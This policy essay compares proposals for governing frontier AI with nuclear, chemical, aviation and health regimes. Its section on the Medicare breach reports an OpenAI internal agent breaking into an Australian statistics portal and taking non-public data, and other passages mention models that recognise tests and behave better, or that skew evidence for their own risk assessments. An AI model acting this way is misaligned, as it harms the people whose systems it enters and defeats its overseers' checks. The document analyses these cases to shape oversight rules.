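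Inspectors give two to five days' notice, depending on the category. They tour the plant, compare records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also analyse a sample, and the company can ask them to run the instrument in a mode that identifies only chemicals relevant to the convention, so that it reveals nothing else about the product. Daley wants AI monitoring to be filterable in this way, which is already routine in chemical inspections.

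Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected only about 240 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 that were liable to inspection. If it had chosen sites at random, each would have been inspected about once every 20 years, although riskier plants get more visits. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which the other government has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Inspections mostly confirm that law-abiding companies are following the rules, and detecting secret weapons programmes is left largely to intelligence agencies.

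Even so, companies accepted the system, and many supported it. The American chemical industry's trade association helped negotiators work out the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. The industry had both its reputation and its exports to protect. Countries in the convention had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it after three years, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

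The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998, and industrial inspections began only in 2000. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, and lets the president block an inspection on national-security grounds. Critics feared that other countries would copy these exceptions, and India did adopt a similar limit on samples. This supports LaRoche and Panda's point that much depends on domestic politics. But Congress wrote the law because the country had joined the treaty, so in this case the international commitment came first.

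| | Commercial nuclear plant | Chemical factory | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and isotopes | Listed chemicals in a sample | Chips and compute, but capability only roughly |
| What the company gains by complying | A licence, fuel and equipment | Trade with other members | Little, unless states tie market access to compliance |
| What an escape puts at risk | The amount stolen | The amount stolen | Unlimited copies |

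Private ownership alone is therefore a weak objection to an AI treaty, since both older systems reach companies through their governments and protect commercial secrets reasonably well. The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. A chemical company that cheats can make only as much poison as its plant allows, so a few visits and a modest chance of discovery may be enough. But one undetected release of a dangerous model could supply everyone who wants it, so an inspectorate that visited a developer once every 20 years would be nearly useless.

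The reward for complying is easier to fix, because governments can create it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system enforced almost entirely through trade. An International AI Organization would agree on minimum safety standards and certify whether each country enforces them. National regulators, rather than the organization, would normally license companies and test models, as they do for airlines.

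Civil aviation shows how the idea works. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but countries can refuse access to their airports. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, however well run, so the whole industry had a reason to press the government for better inspectors.

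Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Certified countries could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones. To be certified, a country might have to write both measures into its own law. Most sanctions fail because each state hopes others will bear the cost. Under this proposal, a country that stopped enforcing the ban could lose its own certification, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing it.

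Leaving the companies to national regulators would also show foreign inspectors less of a developer's technology than an agency built like the IAEA would, and a national regulator could react faster to a breach. Small countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The paper warns that some states might try to use the organisation to gain access to the leading laboratories' technology, and says its rules should guard against that.

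The design leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian systems, and limits on military AI to take much longer. The exclusion was a reasonable way to avoid having rivals inspect each other's secrets, but companies also work for governments, and a state could remove a project from the design's scope by putting it under military authority. The IAEA faces a similar limit in the nuclear powers.

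Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation. Regulators can identify an aircraft by its registration number and inspect it when it lands. If a software company in a certified country uses an uncertified model to help write a program, the program will carry no reliable sign of it. Regulators could block large commercial services and fine their customers, but they would struggle to control open-weight models that people run on their own machines. The ban would work best on companies that want to sell openly, which includes most frontier developers.

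The ban's effect also depends on the size of a country's home market. A country that exports most of its AI services would need to keep its certificate, but the United States and China have very large home markets, and other countries depend on American models and chips. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up those products or drop the ban. The paper suggests that a small group of states might begin and others join later, which is believable only if the group includes at least one market that the leading companies can't do without. The European Union may be large enough. Its AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer models there, with fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

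Certification also needs a common standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms, drawing on the same few international documents, but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the European Union and South Korea, use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical trigger. The same model could therefore be covered in one country but not in another.

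Differences between national laws need not defeat a treaty, because an auditor can check whether a government achieves an agreed result without requiring identical laws, and aviation authorities differ too. But somebody has to define that result precisely, and a new model's capabilities are far harder to assess than an airline's maintenance. Lenient certification would also encourage developers to move to countries with lax rules, just as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience. Port authorities respond by inspecting foreign ships that call there, and a country could similarly test foreign models before allowing their sale.

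### Why excluded states might refuse

All these schemes depend on countries agreeing to join, and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Nuclear history has one famous failure to reach such an agreement and one qualified success.

The international monopoly in the Baruch Plan would have largely removed the problem of private companies, but the plan failed, mainly over who had to act first. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was running, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up any veto over punishment for violations. Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the details of control. Each order suited the country that proposed it. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none,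 but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe, as summarised by Hatz, attribute the failure to growing Cold War tensions, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and little reason to trust an authority that the United States and its friends would dominate. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

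The superpowers then had to persuade other states, some of which had commercial objections. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would expose their companies' secrets while American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to put American civilian plants under IAEA safeguards too. The offer did little for security, since the United States already had thousands of weapons, but it addressed the complaint about unfair competition. Most states eventually joined the treaty.

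Resentment of the division between haves and have-nots has persisted. India refused to join the treaty, and after its tests in 1998 the politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons completely, partly because they thought the nuclear powers had not kept their promise to disarm. None of those powers has joined it.

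An AI version of the Nonproliferation Treaty would probably face more resistance. Panda, in the paper for the Washington meeting, thinks finding a bargain for the haves, the near-havers and the have-nots will be a "tall task". The near-havers may be the hardest to satisfy because they would give up the most. Under the nuclear treaty, a country such as Sweden gave up an expensive weapon but kept its power stations. A government that agreed not to train frontier models would give up part of its future economy and have to trust foreign suppliers for a technology that its hospitals, banks and army might depend on.

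The suppliers are also companies. When the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology, they controlled much of it through their own agencies and export licences. The US government can't promise cheap access to an American company's models unless it pays or compels the company. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body share safe AI technology, with countries that have no frontier developers represented on its board, but somebody would have to pay for this. Excluded states can also download free open-weight models that are only months behind the best, an alternative they lacked in 1968, so the members have to offer them something more valuable.

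According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality. Much would depend on whether its founders accepted the rules themselves. An American government could follow Johnson's example and open its companies' data centres to the same inspections it asked of others. That would be a bigger concession than Johnson's. He could exclude sites with a direct bearing on national security and still include most of civilian industry, but AI companies may serve the public and the armed forces from the same chips.

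## Do rules made for pathogens suit AI models?

A pathogen can copy itself, so in that respect it is more like a file of model weights than plutonium is. Health rules are therefore an attractive source of ideas for governing AI, especially to people who think the nuclear comparison fails because software spreads. Three of these rules have, or could have, AI versions: graded containment in laboratories, early reporting of outbreaks, and the sharing of samples in return for vaccines.

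### How a laboratory chooses its precautions

Since 1984, two US federal health agencies have published a manual that recommends one of four biosafety levels for working with each organism. The level depends on how ill the organism makes people, how it spreads, and whether there is a vaccine or treatment. Salmonella belongs at level 2, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis at level 3, and Ebola at level 4. The level also depends on the type of work, so laboratories handle blood samples containing HIV at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the virus in industrial volumes.

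Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels on this system. Level 1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered Anthropic's models at the time, which sometimes gave information relevant to biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Abilities that someone could bring out for less than 1 per cent of the training cost would also count. Anthropic listed precautions for storing the weights and letting people use the model at each level, and promised to pause training or release if its models' abilities advanced faster than its precautions.

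The storage rules for pathogens suit AI models well. Thieves can do harm with model weights as they can with a virus, and stricter security is a sensible response to a more dangerous model. In both systems, the danger rating also depends on the defences available. A vaccine makes a germ less hazardous to work with, and Anthropic said that a model might drop a level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

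The biosafety manual has no real counterpart to the rules for using a model. A laboratory that stores Ebola never intends to release it to the public, but Anthropic wanted to sell its level 3 models to as many customers as possible.

### Can anyone grade a model before knowing what it can do?

Anthropic itself noted another weakness. The top biosafety levels cover specific germs that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined only levels 2 and 3 and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

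New germs raise a similar problem. In early 2020 American officials told laboratories to grow the new coronavirus at biosafety level 3, partly because it was closely related to the virus that causes SARS. Anthropic could likewise start from what its previous model did. But doctors were already learning about the coronavirus from patients, whereas a company that wants to prevent harm has to grade a model before the public uses it. It therefore has to rely on tests, and a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

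Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of 10,000 attempts. Testers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If users then make a million attempts, about 100 will succeed. Better testers would try the most promising approaches first, but so would determined attackers, who also have more time.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it, but could no longer rule that out. This is reasonable, since a careful biosafety committee also chooses the stricter level when in doubt. But it means a model's level depends partly on how good the tests are.

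Anthropic changed the system repeatedly as it learned more. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself, as first defined, as enough to trigger level 3. It also replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a single level can't describe a model that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at biology.

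In May 2025, about a week before it first applied level 3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the level's security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the weights. That may be right, but Anthropic was changing a standard it was about to apply to itself, which a university laboratory can't do with the biosafety manual.

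By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a specific list of controls for each future level was "overly rigid". It kept the levels as names for the protections it already had. For more capable models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

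Biologists have themselves been moving away from numbered biosafety levels. In 2020 the World Health Organization's laboratory manual dropped the fixed link between a germ's risk group and the type of laboratory, because people were relying on the risk group and overlooking what the work involved. The manual recommends a risk assessment instead. It still makes sense to grade precautions for AI, but probably not on a short numbered scale.

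### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The February 2026 revision also ended the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. The reason was competition and had little to do with whether anyone can grade a model. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

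Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

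In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and grades itself against safety goals it sets. For some reports, it asks an outside reviewer to publish an assessment. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms, so outsiders should learn more than they did under the original policy, though they still can't make the company stop.

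A biology laboratory rarely faces this choice. If it can't afford a level 4 suite, it can study a disease other than Ebola. A frontier developer that leaves the most capable models to competitors may lose its business. A law that applied the same conditions to every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, at least within one country. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should decide which safety arguments are good enough. The company levels have already influenced legislation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI counts frameworks of this type among the foundations of frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

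### When a country has to report an outbreak

Health authorities also need early warning, because containment can fail and most epidemics did not begin in a laboratory. The International Health Regulations give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must notify the WHO of even a single case.

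The regulations also cover governments that don't want to share information. The WHO may follow up reports from other sources and offer to help assess the danger. If the government declines, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is great enough, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). If the WHO's head and the government disagree about whether an event is an international emergency, they have 48 hours to reach agreement before the formal procedure goes ahead anyway. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

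Reporting can harm the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. The regulations reduce this risk a little by generally requiring the WHO to withhold a notification from other governments until it declares an emergency or has another specified reason to share it.

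AI laws have begun to adopt the same method, though there is no agreement on the details. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 27 rules in force on reporting serious AI incidents, some with deadlines taken from older regimes. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents now covers attacks that use AI. South Korea's guidance for financial firms requires a report even if there is only a concern that an incident may occur. India's planned national database would keep reporting separate from punishment. American aviation similarly gives people who report safety problems limited protection from enforcement, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

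*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on what incident reports are for, which is partly why frameworks call for different technical information. An authority trying to stop an incident needs a report quickly, even if it is incomplete, while one trying to learn from the incident can wait for a full explanation. The European Commission asks for the likely cause first and the definitive cause later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and observes that voluntary projects still do most of the reporting.

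A short deadline is useless if an incident doesn't qualify. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for a full response, two for an alert, and three for neither. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, especially since the same people chose the cases and wrote the criteria. The exercise was more useful for exposing gaps in existing laws.

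The largest gap is that the EU's AI Act and California's law mostly require developers to report an incident only after it causes harm. Under California's law, developers must report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief did next. Health officials act on a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues would similarly require developers to report immediately any stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model.

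Laws that assess one incident at a time can also miss harm that builds up. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Millions of such images are a serious harm, even if each one might look like a minor case. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused their illness. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise in such numbers, as banks do with fraud. Epidemiologists already monitor seasonal flu this way, so the health model may fit AI better than a rule about single incidents for slow, widespread harms.

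### The breach of the Medicare portal

The clearest test so far of early warning for AI began before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

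OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

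| Delay | Length | What the health regulations require | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Each country maintains disease surveillance | Developers monitor their agents and review the logs promptly |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | A legal deadline for developers |
| Email to senior officials | 9 days | Each country keeps a contact point that others can always reach | A government contact point for AI incidents |

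If OpenAI had met the health deadlines and a contact point had read its message at once, the delay would have fallen from 92 days to about 57. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that period. It may even give companies a reason not to look for breaches. Developers would also need a duty to monitor their own agents, as countries have to monitor disease.

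Monitoring is harder to spread across many observers for AI than for disease. Patients in an outbreak see many doctors, and journalists or foreign laboratories may hear of it even if a government says nothing. In this case the evidence was in a company's logs overseas, and the Australian agency learned of the breach only when OpenAI told it. However, an AI company can search old logs for an incident it missed, while doctors can't go back and test patients who have recovered and gone home.

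The breach might not have triggered a report even under the newer AI laws, because there is no sign that it injured anyone. The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The plans that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November go further. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce standards on every frontier company operating in Australia. Companies would have to report quickly when a model behaved in ways its developers had not intended, and would face fines for breaking the standards. Parliament has not yet passed any of this, and it is still unclear whether the June breach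 broke Australian law.

### Exchanging samples for vaccines

Scientists can't make a vaccine without a sample of the germ or its genetic sequence, and the country that has the sample may not be able to afford the vaccine. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu after it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. A 2011 agreement settled this dispute for influenza. Manufacturers that use the WHO's flu network contribute money and promise a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic.

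The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produced during a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that. The members left the details to an annex, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026 and still haven't finished. They disagree over whether companies must sign a contract before they use a sequence, and what companies owe when there is no pandemic. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

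In AI, the closest equivalent to sharing a pathogen sample is giving testers access to a model. This is easier to do safely than sharing a virus, because testers can send questions to a model on the company's computers without receiving a copy. They learn less this way than they would from the weights, and may miss abilities that a little extra training would bring out. But a company can widen a trusted tester's access in stages, which isn't possible with a live virus because the receiving laboratory gets all of it at once.

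The exchange suits AI poorly. An outbreak can begin almost anywhere, so a poor country may hold something that rich countries urgently need. Frontier models come from a few companies in a few countries, and those companies control both the possible hazard and the benefits, so a country without a developer has no equivalent of a sample to withhold. Australia did have records from its own server, which could help researchers understand what the agent had done. Such records might give a country some bargaining power after an incident, but probably not enough to get cheap access to the best models.

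### A virus has no owner

One objection to the comparison underlies many of these problems. A natural germ has no owner or plans, and it offers no benefit that people want to spread.

The fact that companies own AI models matters less for reporting than it seems to. Nobody owns bird flu, but farmers who will lose their flocks have a reason to hide an outbreak, and governments worry about tourism and exports, so health rules have long had to deal with commercial secrecy. Ownership also helps regulators, who can fine a company and order it to keep records.

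A more serious difference is that some AI models can recognise a test and behave better until it ends, which germs can't do even though they evolve resistance to drugs, sometimes quickly. Health statistics also come from people and instruments that the germ can't influence. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, and that some of the evidence could then be manipulated. A surveillance system for AI therefore needs checks on the evidence itself, which the health regulations don't provide.

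AI models are useful and pathogens are not, which matters most for containment. Quarantine is expensive because it stops people from working and travelling, but no one loses anything of value when the virus is contained. Restricting a model takes away something its users value, and its developer will lose money immediately. Health officials can aim for no cases at all, but an AI regulator has to permit wide use of the product it is trying to make safe.

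### Germs that laboratories make

Defenders of the health comparison can answer that the objection picks the wrong germs. A virus that scientists alter on purpose has a maker, a funder and often a useful aim, such as a vaccine. Nobody fully knows what it can do until it exists. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic threat. (The experiments also began a long argument about whether to publish the methods.)

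Laboratory rules offer an answer to Anthropic's worry about grading systems that nobody has built. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set four containment levels for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, when nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. The rules started out strict, and officials relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. For the riskiest experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers could start a new model with few permissions and no internet access, then relax the limits as they gathered evidence that it was safe. They would need to be more cautious than the biologists were, because a model might behave well only during testing.

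American officials later tried to judge dangerous experiments before they began. After a funding pause from 2014 to 2017, government funders had to send proposals for expert review if the work could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the first years, and critics thought the funders were interpreting the rule too narrowly. An AI regulator could similarly review plans for large training runs, but predicting a model's abilities from its training plan is at least as hard as predicting the result of a virus experiment, and developers would have the same reason as the funders to interpret the rule narrowly.

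Laboratory rules on accidents would have suited the Medicare case better than the outbreak rules. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), American laboratories must tell the NIH within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill, and must explain what happened. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report that an internal agent had broken into an outside system, whether or not the agent had taken anyone's records.

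The comparison with laboratories works best for models that a company is still training, testing or using internally. Once a company sells a model or publishes its weights, the model is no longer contained. The NIH rules also bind institutions that take NIH money for this kind of research, while private laboratories without such funding mostly follow them by choice. That gap would be much larger for AI, because frontier AI companies raise their money from investors, whereas university biologists can seldom do without federal grants. A government that wanted the same rule for AI companies would have to pass a law.

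## Do nuclear secrecy rules make AI safer?

Outbreak and laboratory rules work only if people report what went wrong. Nuclear weapons policy grew out of secrecy, for good reason, since published research on plutonium could have helped Hitler's physicists. AI developers also have things that others could misuse, such as model weights. But nuclear history gives much stronger support for locking up those weights than for hiding evidence that a model is dangerous.

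### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He applied for a patent and later gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. In January 1939 he learned that German chemists had split uranium. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, a bomb might be possible.

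In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its results.

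The plan failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team believed in open science and needed recognition to raise money. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and a mistaken press report had led them to think that Americans had already announced the key result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

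Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium. By that summer a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission before publication, with no government involvement.

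It is hard to tell how much this helped. Katja Grace's study for MIRI, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found that Szilard's patent achieved nothing. It found that his other efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz reads the study as finding limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds a reason to doubt the carbon story: Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

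### Secret from the moment it exists

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves divided it into compartments, so that people knew only what their own job required. Most workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what it was making.

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent after the war with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the act created a category, called Restricted Data, that is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. The rule can apply to anyone who produces such data, even someone working at home with no government contract. The 1954 act that opened nuclear power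 to companies kept the category but let companies apply for access.

The doctrine's main court test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then ran the article, and no higher court decided whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech.

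A government would probably find it harder to make AI training methods born secret in the same way. In 1946 the American government owned nearly all the relevant research and knew what it wanted to protect. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists secrecy among the differences between the two technologies, because AI research is more international, more widely held and more public. A legal definition broad enough to cover next year's important training method would probably also cover much of what is already in textbooks.

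### What the secrecy achieved and what it cost

Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its compartmentalization. In 1944 the head of the Soviet atomic programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb.

Ord concludes that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak to rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. The Soviet cases fit that range. A summary of a July 1941 British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow by September. American scientists had isolated plutonium by early 1941, and in March 1943 Moscow learned that it could be used in a bomb. Ord uses the estimate to argue against a plan in which an AI developer builds very powerful systems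 first and then uses its lead to make them safe. The lead would be too short, so safety research has to happen alongside the rest of development.

Ord admits that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it had unusual help from Western communists. The figures also describe the theft of ideas, after which the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole model weights would mostly avoid that extra delay.

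Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that America was working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists vanished from the journals. In August 1945 Groves released an official history of the project that was meant to leave out some technical details. The first edition mistakenly mentioned one of them, a problem called reactor poisoning, and the second edition dropped the sentence. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem mattered.

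Secrecy did serious harm to the American government itself. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a military plan from January 1946 that assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stockpile was. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the bomb by October 1945, so the Soviets already knew some of the secrets that hampered American planners.

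Secrecy also delayed serious thinking about international control until after Hiroshima, when negotiators had only months to prepare. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. One historical case can't show how large the effect was, and the talks on international control would probably have failed anyway. The damage to planning is better documented than the damage to trust.

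### Four things that a developer might keep secret

| What is secret | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief could harm | Researchers and small firms that want to study or adapt the model |
| Training methods | The developer, for as long as it stays ahead | Outside scientists, and the public if the method makes models safer |
| Specific dangerous knowledge | Possible victims of an attack | Scientists who need the details to prepare a defence |
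| Evidence of risks and incidents | Companies or officials who want to avoid blame | Users, regulators, other developers and the next victims |

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights. They do harm if they leak, nobody can recall them, and hardly anyone needs a copy to judge whether the model is safe, since testers can usually work on the developer's computers. Weights are also easier to guard than a training method, which a spy can memorise, because stealing them means copying a file of about a terabyte. If a company limits the data leaving its most secure computers to one megabyte a second, copying the file will take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. Groves's compartments also make sense here, because most employees can do their work without being able to copy the weights.

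Training methods are much harder to keep secret. Once physicists knew about fission in 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. AI researchers often work on the same problems at the same time, and they change employers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model without explaining how it had trained it, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model along with its method. OpenAI's release had already revealed the most useful fact, that the approach worked. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise showed that an atomic bomb worked, and Stalin expanded his programme at once.

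A few months' lead may still be valuable to a company, or to a government that fears a rival. But a method for making models safer benefits the public more if every developer has it, so a rule that made all training research secret would hide some of the research the public most needs developers to share.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had to decide how to handle specific dangerous knowledge in 2011, when Dutch and American teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets wanted to publish their work. Supporters of publication said that laboratories could then watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Opponents feared that a terrorist or a careless scientist would use the papers to recreate the virus.

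In December an American government advisory board recommended a compromise much like Szilard's. The journals *Science* and *Nature* would print the general findings but omit the methods and the exact mutations, and officials would send those details to people who needed them. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified, getting the details across borders, and stopping recipients from passing them on. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for the American paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. Both appeared in full by June.

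The absence of a known attack since then doesn't prove that publication was safe. The clearer lesson is that a system for selective sharing must be in place before a dispute starts. The physicists of 1940 managed to share selectively because they were a small group who mostly knew one another, and the fall of France had just persuaded the doubters.

AI developers face the same problem when they test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The test questions, and especially the correct answers, may help an attacker. Developers can keep those private and still publish what kind of help they tested for, how the model scored, and what they did in response. Vetted outsiders can check the private material.

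### Hiding evidence of danger

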